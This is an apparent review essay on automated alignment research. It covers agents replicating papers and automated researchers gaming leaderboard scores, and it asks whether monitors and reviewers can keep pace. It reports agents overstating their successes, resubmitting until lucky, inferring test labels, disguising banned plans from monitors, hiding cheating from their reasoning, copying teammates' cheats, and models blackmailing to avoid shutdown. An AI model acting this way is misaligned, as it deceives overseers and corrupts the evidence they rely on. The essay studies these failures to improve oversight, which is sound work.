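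The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, while the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, but only 10 of its attempts had succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 but had 27. Three people who graded the attempts without seeing the auditor's scores reached similar verdicts to the auditor's.

These rates probably understate what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They also note that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an earlier test that includes only papers whose code is known to work. The 41% success rate for reruns therefore reflects weaker models and the difficulty of getting newly published code to run on a different computer.

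Stronger models had mixed results elsewhere:

- Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others on 85 claims. The best setup succeeded on 53%, and agents did worst when they had only the paper's text to work from.
- *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) makes an agent record evidence for each result and ignores its final message when deciding whether it has finished. According to a summary, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, all 12 runs on four papers passed, with 158 results matched. However, the runs split the papers into results differently and varied in how closely they matched the numbers.
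- *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) asked agents to rebuild social-science results without the original code. They matched the direction of individual estimates more often than guessing would, but had trouble with whole tables and papers.

Few studies compare AI agents with people at replicating papers. On PaperBench, where agents write the code for machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent in early 2025 scored 27% on a set of papers on which people scored 41%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) found no later results for that test. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an older effort that succeeded on 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code, but it covered different papers and had no fixed computing budget.

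Training can improve how agents replicate research. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed one figure at a time from well-known papers and gave agents 60 minutes to recreate it from a scaled-down experiment. They trained a small model, Faraday, to direct OpenAI's coding agent. Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the tasks from fields outside its training, and was less prone to hard-coding the output. The judge that scored the work ran on GPT-5.5 and had also supplied the training signal, so Faraday may have learned to produce work that this judge rates highly. However, human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge had rated it higher.

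Few tests cover replication rather than reproduction. One is *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which has agents test 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences without giving them the new data they need.

### What a failed attempt means

When an agent can't reproduce a result, the original may be wrong, or the agent may have made a mistake. In 76 of the RECLAIM attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these were due to the agent and how many to random variation or different hardware, because no person repeated the experiments on the same machines.

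Suppose 10% of a team's results are wrong, and an agent reproduces 41% of the correct results and 5% of the wrong ones. If it fails to reproduce a result, the chance that the result is wrong rises only from 10% to 15%. If it succeeds, the chance falls to about 1%. With an agent this weak, success is much more informative than failure. If a better agent could reproduce 90% of correct results instead of 41%, a failure would raise the chance of an error to 51%.

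A matching result supports a replication only if the agent did not copy the expected number. The agents in RECLAIM knew the expected results, so the auditor had to trace each reported number to the run that produced it. A team checking its own work could withhold the number, as MechEvalAgent does. It could also have the agent reproduce an intermediate figure before the main experiment, as the successful agents in RECLAIM did when they had to rebuild part of a method.

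In summer 2026, 1,221 people in a public event used coding agents to check claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that an automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and every claim it examined in 266 of them (12%). In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was contested or apparently false. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong.

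The attempts also uncovered errors that a rerun would have repeated. In one paper, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) differed between the theory and the code. In another, padding tokens, which only fill out short inputs, had distorted the evaluation.

Many of the other attempts were too small to be conclusive. The organisers offered early participants $20 each in computing credit, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). One logbook from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerns a paper on deception probes in models that learn to cheat on coding tasks. The participant's agent only asked Claude Haiku 4.5 five maths questions through a public interface, which can't be used to test a probe because it doesn't give access to activations. The logbook labels the work "toy-scale" and contains no claim of verified results, but someone who only counted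 attempts would think the paper had been tested.

### Replications of alignment papers

Alignment research has few published replications, and their results tend to be mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated Anthropic experiments in which models that learned to cheat during training also became misaligned in other ways. It used openly available models and training environments, and found that the models consistently learned to cheat but became severely misaligned on only some tests. This supports the original finding that models learn to cheat, and suggests that whether they also become misaligned in other ways depends on the model or the training setup.

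The replication also produced a new finding that rerunning the original code could not have revealed. When training penalised models for drifting too far from their original behaviour, the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described a real attempt at solving the problem.

Anthropic repeated the three training stages used to create an earlier model whose hidden objective is to exploit the biases of the system that rewards it. Attempts to expose the new model's objective through conversation alone failed, so other researchers can use the model to test better detection methods.

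*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* sets out a plan for a team that would do this work routinely. The team would rebuild each paper exactly as written, then check whether the claim survives a statistical test, holds for other model families and beats a properly implemented baseline. It would treat a replication as no more trustworthy than the original, so before reporting a failure it would ask the original authors for help, and it would list what it had tried. The plan includes a forecast that most papers will hold up with at most two very minor issues, but this forecast is about influential papers written by people. MechEvalAgent's results give little reason to expect the same of an agent's newly finished work.

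## Gamed scores in automated alignment research

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) may try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores highest. If one of them gets a high score through a shortcut, the AAR is likely to keep it.

A silent metric bug is a fault in the scoring code, but a score can be gamed even when that code is correct. Suppose a metric is meant to measure how much a model learns from a teacher, and an agent raises the score with a method that ignores the teacher. Recomputing the score from the raw answers would give the same number, so a reviewer would have to examine the method or test it on new data to find the problem.

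### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment gave AARs the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other. The task was to judge which of two chat responses was better.

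The metric was performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (fully supervised student's score − weak teacher's score)

The fully supervised student is the same strong model trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the fully supervised student 80%. If a student trained on the teacher's labels is right 75% of the time, its PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 0.75, while a student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

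Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AARs running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. They shared their findings and code, worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The team next tried two of the AARs' methods on datasets about whether a maths answer or code is correct. The team could change the methods' settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and that the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on coding.

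On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary says this test used the AARs' "most effective method", but Wen and colleagues describe a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested on a production model. Wen and colleagues also tried only one simple way of extracting the production model's preferences, so the result is weak evidence against the method they tested.

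### How the AARs gamed the score

Some AARs found shortcuts in the maths and coding datasets. For example, the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so a student could pick it and ignore the teacher.

In other cases, the AARs tried many random seeds and kept the best result. A random seed sets the chance elements of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently with each seed. If PGR typically varies by 0.05 from seed to seed, the best of 20 seeds will be about 0.09 above the method's true average.

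AARs also inferred some of the test labels from their scores. Wen and colleagues had removed all labels from the agents' workspaces, but the scoring service returned a score for every submission.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries. But none of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the AARs found new ones.

Even without cheating, the 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. The AARs could submit as often as they liked, which made the test set essentially a validation set (data for choosing between methods), as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.94 and 0.47 are better evidence, because the AARs developed the methods on different data. The lower coding score doesn't prove that the 0.97 was inflated, though, since the method may suit coding less well.

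### Ten alignment failures

In the August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AARs train small open models to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They chose problems with public benchmarks partly because they consider such problems comparatively safe to automate. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method had about half an hour of training.

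A separate evaluator scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks and calculated how much of the safety gap the method had closed. For example, a method that raises a model's honesty from 40% to 70% of cases has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The overall score was the geometric mean of the results, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark score unimproved.

The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the AARs never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in nearly all the tests with Petri, an automated audit in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another.

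These held-out results make it unlikely that the AARs merely gamed the benchmarks, but the highest scores may exaggerate the gains. On deception, the untrained model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they don't claim that gains generally level off near the top of the leaderboard.

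The AARs' methods also had to pass a fairly lenient check on general capabilities. Chen and colleagues report that scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Every method passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was statistically significant, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all ten falling would have been about 1 in 1,000. The claim in Anthropic's summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

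The comparison with people also favours the AARs. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each, and the best AAR method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the AARs' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AARs closed 85% of the gap on average and the researchers 20%, but the AAR figure averages only the winners of several runs, while the human figure averages all six proposals. The AARs' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

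Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the 65% comes from the same Petri audit whose score Sonnet 5 was trying to improve, so it may partly reflect overfitting.

### What the monitor may have missed

After each run, an AI monitor read the AARs' transcripts in sections, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed any that looked suspicious. It confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%), or about four per alignment failure.

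In 26 of the 39 transcripts, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In one, the agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. Some transcripts contained more than one kind of attempt. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

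The 2.4% is the rate of detected cheating. Chen and colleagues don't report the monitor's recall, which could make the true rate much higher.

| Monitor's recall | Transcripts with cheating | Share of 1,601 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 39 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 49 | 3.0% |
| 50% | 78 | 4.9% |
| 20% | 195 | 12.2% |

High recall is plausible, since the best monitors in Hall and Thompson's test caught nearly all the reward hacking. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its written reasoning. Other models may not do this. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that small open models trained in an environment that rewarded cheating often left the cheating out of their reasoning or presented it as legitimate.

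Undetected cheating matters most if the method that cheated ranks first. Chen and colleagues say that no cheating attempt became a method they reported, but this covers only the attempts they found. Suppose 2% of methods involve undetected cheating, and each of these is ten times as likely to rank first as an honest method. The top method would then involve undetected cheating 17% of the time. The held-out benchmark and the Petri audit offer some protection because they don't depend on the monitor detecting the cheating.

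People can miss gaming too. Arcadia Impact, an organisation that runs automated alignment research, describes three runs in which four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard. A researcher who knew the first task well reported that all the agents had done valuable work, but one had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicate entries in a row. The team found out by copying the agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy what its goal was and whether it would act differently without a competition.

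In another run, the agents had to improve a blog post that an AI judge graded. They noticed that identical text could score 3.0 or 5.75, and began to resubmit the same post repeatedly. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team told the agents to try something new, but they soon went back to resubmitting. Arcadia Impact suspects that the task may have encouraged this behavior, since its instructions specified which conclusion to argue for.

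In the most successful run, the agents quickly reached the maximum score. With no points left to gain, they designed harder tests for themselves and found a useful result. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but a repeat of this run went much the same way.

### Cheating that spreads

AARs often share code and results, so one agent's shortcut can reach the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct solution could pass, and the instructions forbade cheating.

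Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, compared with 33% of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced most of this difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. This is worrying for AAR projects because their instructions usually explain how scoring works.

Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced cheating but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the team's records also cheated. In networks of 256 agents where nobody labelled the work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

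The cheating also carried over to new problems, though mainly within one conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% against 32%.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In one experiment with a single cheater, without a warning 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

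Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, used only programming tasks, and relied mainly on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. But Hu and colleagues found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A team therefore can't assume that its agents will resist copying cheats just because a related model did.

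Keeping AARs apart would prevent this kind of spread, but it would probably slow the research. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum in one sycophancy run, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% with the forum. They did only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance. One compromise is to let agents share a result only after it passes a hidden test, much as Vaid recommends. Vaid also suggests deleting rejected cheats from the shared record, though nobody has tested whether this works.

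### Four safeguards compared

The two Anthropic experiments used or considered four main safeguards, and each works better against some kinds of gaming than others.

| Safeguard | Dataset shortcuts | Lucky seeds | Learning test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld dataset | Reveals them if the new data lacks the shortcut | Reveals them, since luck doesn't carry over | Reveals it, since the labels are different |
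| Limit on submissions | Little effect | Helps if very strict | Helps if very strict |
| Logs outside the agent's reach | Record the method | Show how many attempts the agent made | Show the pattern of submissions |
| Monitor that reads proposals | Catches those it recognises | Misses them if the code is legitimate | Misses it if it happens outside the proposed code |

A withheld dataset is the most useful of the four because it can expose gaming that nobody predicted. But it has to differ from the original data in a way that makes shortcuts fail. Wen and colleagues included harder or unfamiliar problems in their maths and coding tests, and the AARs' shortcuts worked on those too.

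Testing on withheld benchmarks can show that a method's gains don't carry over. Chen and colleagues had one team of AARs optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the AARs hadn't seen, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). In similar runs on harmful requests, some methods got high safety scores by making the model refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. A separate check for excessive refusals detected these methods.

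Withheld data also becomes less reliable as a test if agents keep receiving scores on it. Arcadia Impact's agents never saw the held-out data, but they saw a score for each submission and could exploit noise in the scores. Researchers can make a test set less reliable in the same way. Chen and colleagues used the held-out benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so they treated it as validation data and relied on Petri for the final test.

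In the April experiment, limiting submissions did little to prevent gaming unless the limit was extremely strict, at about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the AARs planned their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score. The August experiment required agents to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, which made the test labels harder to learn. The evaluator ran the model on questions that the agents couldn't see and returned only overall scores.

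Logs let someone else find out what an agent did, though they don't stop it from cheating. Wen and colleagues kept important logs outside the AARs' workspaces so that the agents couldn't delete them by accident.

The August experiment's monitor read each method's code before it ran and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with a short paper that the AAR had to write before seeing any results. The evaluator did not score unapproved code, and any edit required a new approval. These checks are stricter than only giving agents rules. *PostTrainBench* (2026), which has agents train small models to do well on benchmarks, uses an AI judge to look for banned data and gives agents caught cheating the untrained model's score. *BAITBENCH* reports that some agents trained on the test data anyway.

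Two-thirds of the cheating that Chen and colleagues found came from an agent resubmitting a legitimate method until it got a lucky score. A monitor that reads proposals can't stop this. A better remedy is to retrain the top few methods with new seeds and report their average scores. If each method takes half an hour to train, retraining the top five with three seeds each would take less than eight hours on one processor.

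## Whether checking can keep pace with automated alignment research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research will contain errors that every reviewer overlooks, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone. Unlike a trick that researchers notice and can then patch, these errors would go unfixed.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to judge the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an assessment could look convincing but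 be wrong. The plan would also fail if an early agent sabotaged the research or if nobody found a way to align the next one, but they set those possibilities aside.

Their argument has four main premises:

1. A safety assessment depends on judgements that people supervise badly.
2. Agents trained on human approval will make errors that people miss.
3. Agents' errors are correlated, so many studies can be wrong together.
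4. Developers can't wait for deployment to reveal a mistake, because the mistake could be catastrophic.

### Judgements that people supervise badly

Some research tasks, such as writing code for a specified experiment, are crisp, meaning that there is a clear way to tell whether someone has done them correctly. A fuzzy task has no clear test, though people may still judge it well. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues define hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

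Calculating the deception probe's AUROC is a crisp task, but deciding how much a good AUROC should raise confidence that a more capable model isn't scheming is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Researchers can't safely find out whether a model is scheming by giving it a chance to cause real harm, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and probes, then judge how informative these are. Combining dozens of such results into one probability is just as hard to supervise.

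Chen and colleagues, whose AARs reduced ten alignment failures, cite this argument but reply that their work is comparatively safe because a benchmark score, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. But the team had to choose the benchmarks, after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate, and whether a benchmark captures deception is a fuzzy question. Some of the scores also come from an AI judge. They acknowledge that a new kind of failure may have no benchmark at all. Another version of their study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which omits the word "reliably".

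Jan Leike, a co-author of Anthropic's April experiment, is also optimistic about measurement. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, for example with PGR for weak-to-strong supervision and automated audits for released models. In other areas, they could write a rubric, let agents optimise it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit. But he also reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team spent much of 2025 trying to apply scalable oversight (methods that help people judge work beyond their unaided ability) to them. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the rubric. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually make that decision, and a flaw in an agent's metric would then affect every later study that optimised it.

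One reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, thinks the fuzzy part is smaller than it looks. The reader works on verifying AI for physical systems, where engineers list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and check the system's behaviour in each. This replaces part of an overall judgement with a measurement. The reader concedes that good coverage doesn't make a test relevant to alignment, and that the method works poorly on a system that behaves differently because someone is measuring it.

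### Errors that reviewers miss

An agent could cause that last problem by accident. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that writes a test for scheming and names the file scheming_test.py. If the model under test can see the name, it can tell that it is being tested and may behave well for that reason. The code would run and compute the right score, and a reviewer would probably find the file name sensible. They think a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, but human researchers also like descriptive file names, so they may be more likely to make it than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. An agent could also leak the same information in ways that no person would think to check, since models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues.

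Training could also make errors harder to find. If people reward research that looks correct to them, an agent learns to avoid the errors they notice but gets no signal about the others. Suppose its drafts contain ten errors that reviewers would catch and two that they wouldn't, and training removes nine of the ten. The drafts now contain three errors instead of twelve, but reviewers would miss two of them.

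The research in this example has improved, and no more errors survive review than before. More errors would get through review only if training also created new ones, for instance by rewarding persuasive mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. The figures they cite are for cruder failures, all of which were caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

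Human research also contains undetected errors, so automated research has to be compared with human work. The human projects in *The Story is Not the Science* failed nearly as many checklist items as the agents' projects. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues attribute that record mostly to repeated correction. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light, until new experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon it. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

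None of this measures whether reviewers miss more errors in agents' work than in people's. A direct test would give the same reviewers projects by agents and by people, with known errors and the authors' names removed.

Checking can also take much less time than doing the research. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their AARs' methods than they would have needed to come up with the methods themselves. One method, which they describe as alien, trains the strong model on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the model's internal picture of the data. This approach is unusual but easy to follow.

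Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify methods to appear if researchers reward only results, and they suggest training agents to be legible. It is unclear whether such methods have begun to appear. In their experiment, the methods' complexity rose at first and then levelled off while scores kept rising, but in the August experiment, complexity rose over time for all ten failures. Even a method that is quick to understand can rely on a shortcut that nobody predicted.

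Even if checking a method takes only an hour, checking all 1,601 methods in the August experiment would take one person 40 working weeks. Checking only the ten winners would take little more than a day. Reviewers of a safety assessment that draws on hundreds of studies can save time this way only if someone picks out the important studies. If an agent picks them, people have to trust its judgement on a fuzzy question.

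### Shared blind spots

AI reviewers could do much of the checking, and they are improving quickly, as the tests with planted errors in economics papers showed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They praised AI reviewers for finding discrepancies in code, including one that nobody could have found from the manuscript alone. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that changing the prompt raised Claude Code's detection of planted errors by more than 30 percentage points, though these errors were all of four types the researchers had chosen in advance.

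How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of them.

Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to every reviewer. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall, made up of the invisible 10% and one-ninth of the other 90%. The share that *n* reviewers all miss is:

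missed by all = 10% + 90% × (1/9)ⁿ

| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if 10% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

No number of reviewers gets below 10%.

The 10% is made up, but AI models do share errors to about this extent. In the example, the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.44, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models from seven developers, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two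 responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count for about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

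Choosing models from different companies barely helped in either study. It may still be worth doing, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate weaker models, especially those from their own company. A judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

Hossain and colleagues raised a panel's effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five much weaker models to six frontier ones. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Adding people might work better. Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as the AI panel, though the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and the human majority also defined the right answers.

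Neither study tested judges on research code, and Kohli warns that the correlation may be different there. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested something closer to research review by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This looks more like a shared weakness than chance, which is worrying for alignment research because the misleading write-ups that Epoch AI found mostly left things out.

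AI reviewers can also be too quick to give a verdict. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested whether models notice when a translation into formal language departs from the original. GPT-6 Astra could usually tell whether a translation was faulty, but it found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty ones. When the researchers withheld context needed to settle the question, the model usually supplied its own assumption. A reviewer that does this would judge fuzzy questions poorly, because the evidence on them is often inconclusive.

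A team can measure how often its reviewers miss the same errors by giving them all one set of known errors, including omissions, and counting those that every reviewer misses. The result would apply only to errors like those in the set.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Evidence can be correlated too. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. Even if each paper is sound on its own, the assessment that combines them could be badly overconfident.

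Suppose the probability of scheming is 20% before any research, and each study has a 50% chance of detecting a scheming agent and never raises a false alarm. If the studies are independent, ten favourable results reduce the probability to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind all ten studies is wrong, in which case they would all miss a scheming agent. The probability of scheming after ten favourable results is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. An eleventh study based on the same theory would hardly change this, but a test of the theory could.

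Another LessWrong reader compares this to the pricing of bundled loans before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts used data from a period when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely the loans were to fail together. Each model looked sound on its own, but the models all went wrong at the same time.

Another reply is that people would not be so confident. If they know that some AI-generated research is bad, but not which, they will give all of it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. People would stay close to their original opinions, and the main harm would be lost productivity.

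This seems right for readers who know roughly how unreliable the research is. It is less reassuring when a developer has a finished model and a commercial reason to believe good news. Giving each of the ten papers less weight also doesn't correct for the assumption they share.

### Learning from deployment

In most fields, mistakes eventually show up in practice. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out that developers can measure AI capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Charlie Griffin, also at the UK AI Security Institute, describes some alignment tasks as "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). The surest way to find out whether a powerful agent would abuse an opportunity is to give it that opportunity. Griffin worries that agents may therefore speed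 up capabilities research more than alignment research.

Current models do allow some trial and error. In tests in 2025, several leading models would blackmail people to prevent their own shutdown. Leike reports that Anthropic added some training data to counter this kind of misbehaviour, and that the rate has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. He expects the move to automated researchers to be gradual, so that safeguards can improve along with the models. He also thinks people need only align an agent about as good at alignment research as they are. They could understand its work, and it could then work out how to align something smarter.

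Being able to read the work may not be enough to catch its faults. The auditors in the sabotage experiment could read everything and still missed most of the faults an expert had hidden. Leike himself describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because models aren't yet superhuman. Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can reliably test their methods only on models weaker than people. So the disagreement is largely about whether the last models that can fail safely will be similar enough to the first dangerous ones for the lessons to apply.

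### Training and oversight

One proposed remedy is to train agents on tasks with checkable answers and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks whose answers are harder to check. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which might make it better at designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that researchers could tell whether this had worked. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, an agent could predict their results perfectly while learning little about honesty. To measure whether the skill had carried over, researchers would also have to grade the task they don't know how to grade. They would need either a theory good enough to predict how training generalises or a better way to grade fuzzy work.

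Scalable oversight might provide the better grades. Most proposals break a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue until they have narrowed their dispute to a single point that a person can judge. But some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Breaking up the question helps only if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues say it is unknown how often this is true in alignment research.

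Putting the answers back together is even harder. Debate treats a claim as a series of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that may depend on the same hidden assumption. According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing method handles this satisfactorily. They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts draw networks showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other. This would help with known connections, such as two papers that use the same technique, but not with connections nobody has noticed.

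Leike proposes having agents replicate the most interesting results many times. This would expose lucky results, but not a misunderstanding that all the agents share. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion has tried building an interface that displays each project's hypothesis, a replication script and any assumptions or datasets it shares with other projects. A fault in one dataset would then cast doubt on every project that used it. The participant hasn't yet found a version worth switching to.

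Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing remedies on questions with known answers. These could be tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, or research completed after the agent's training data ends. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from only the new studies, and its accuracy would show how much information the new studies had preserved. People could check a few studies far more carefully than thousands. But if the original studies all made the same mistake, an accurate condensation would reproduce it.
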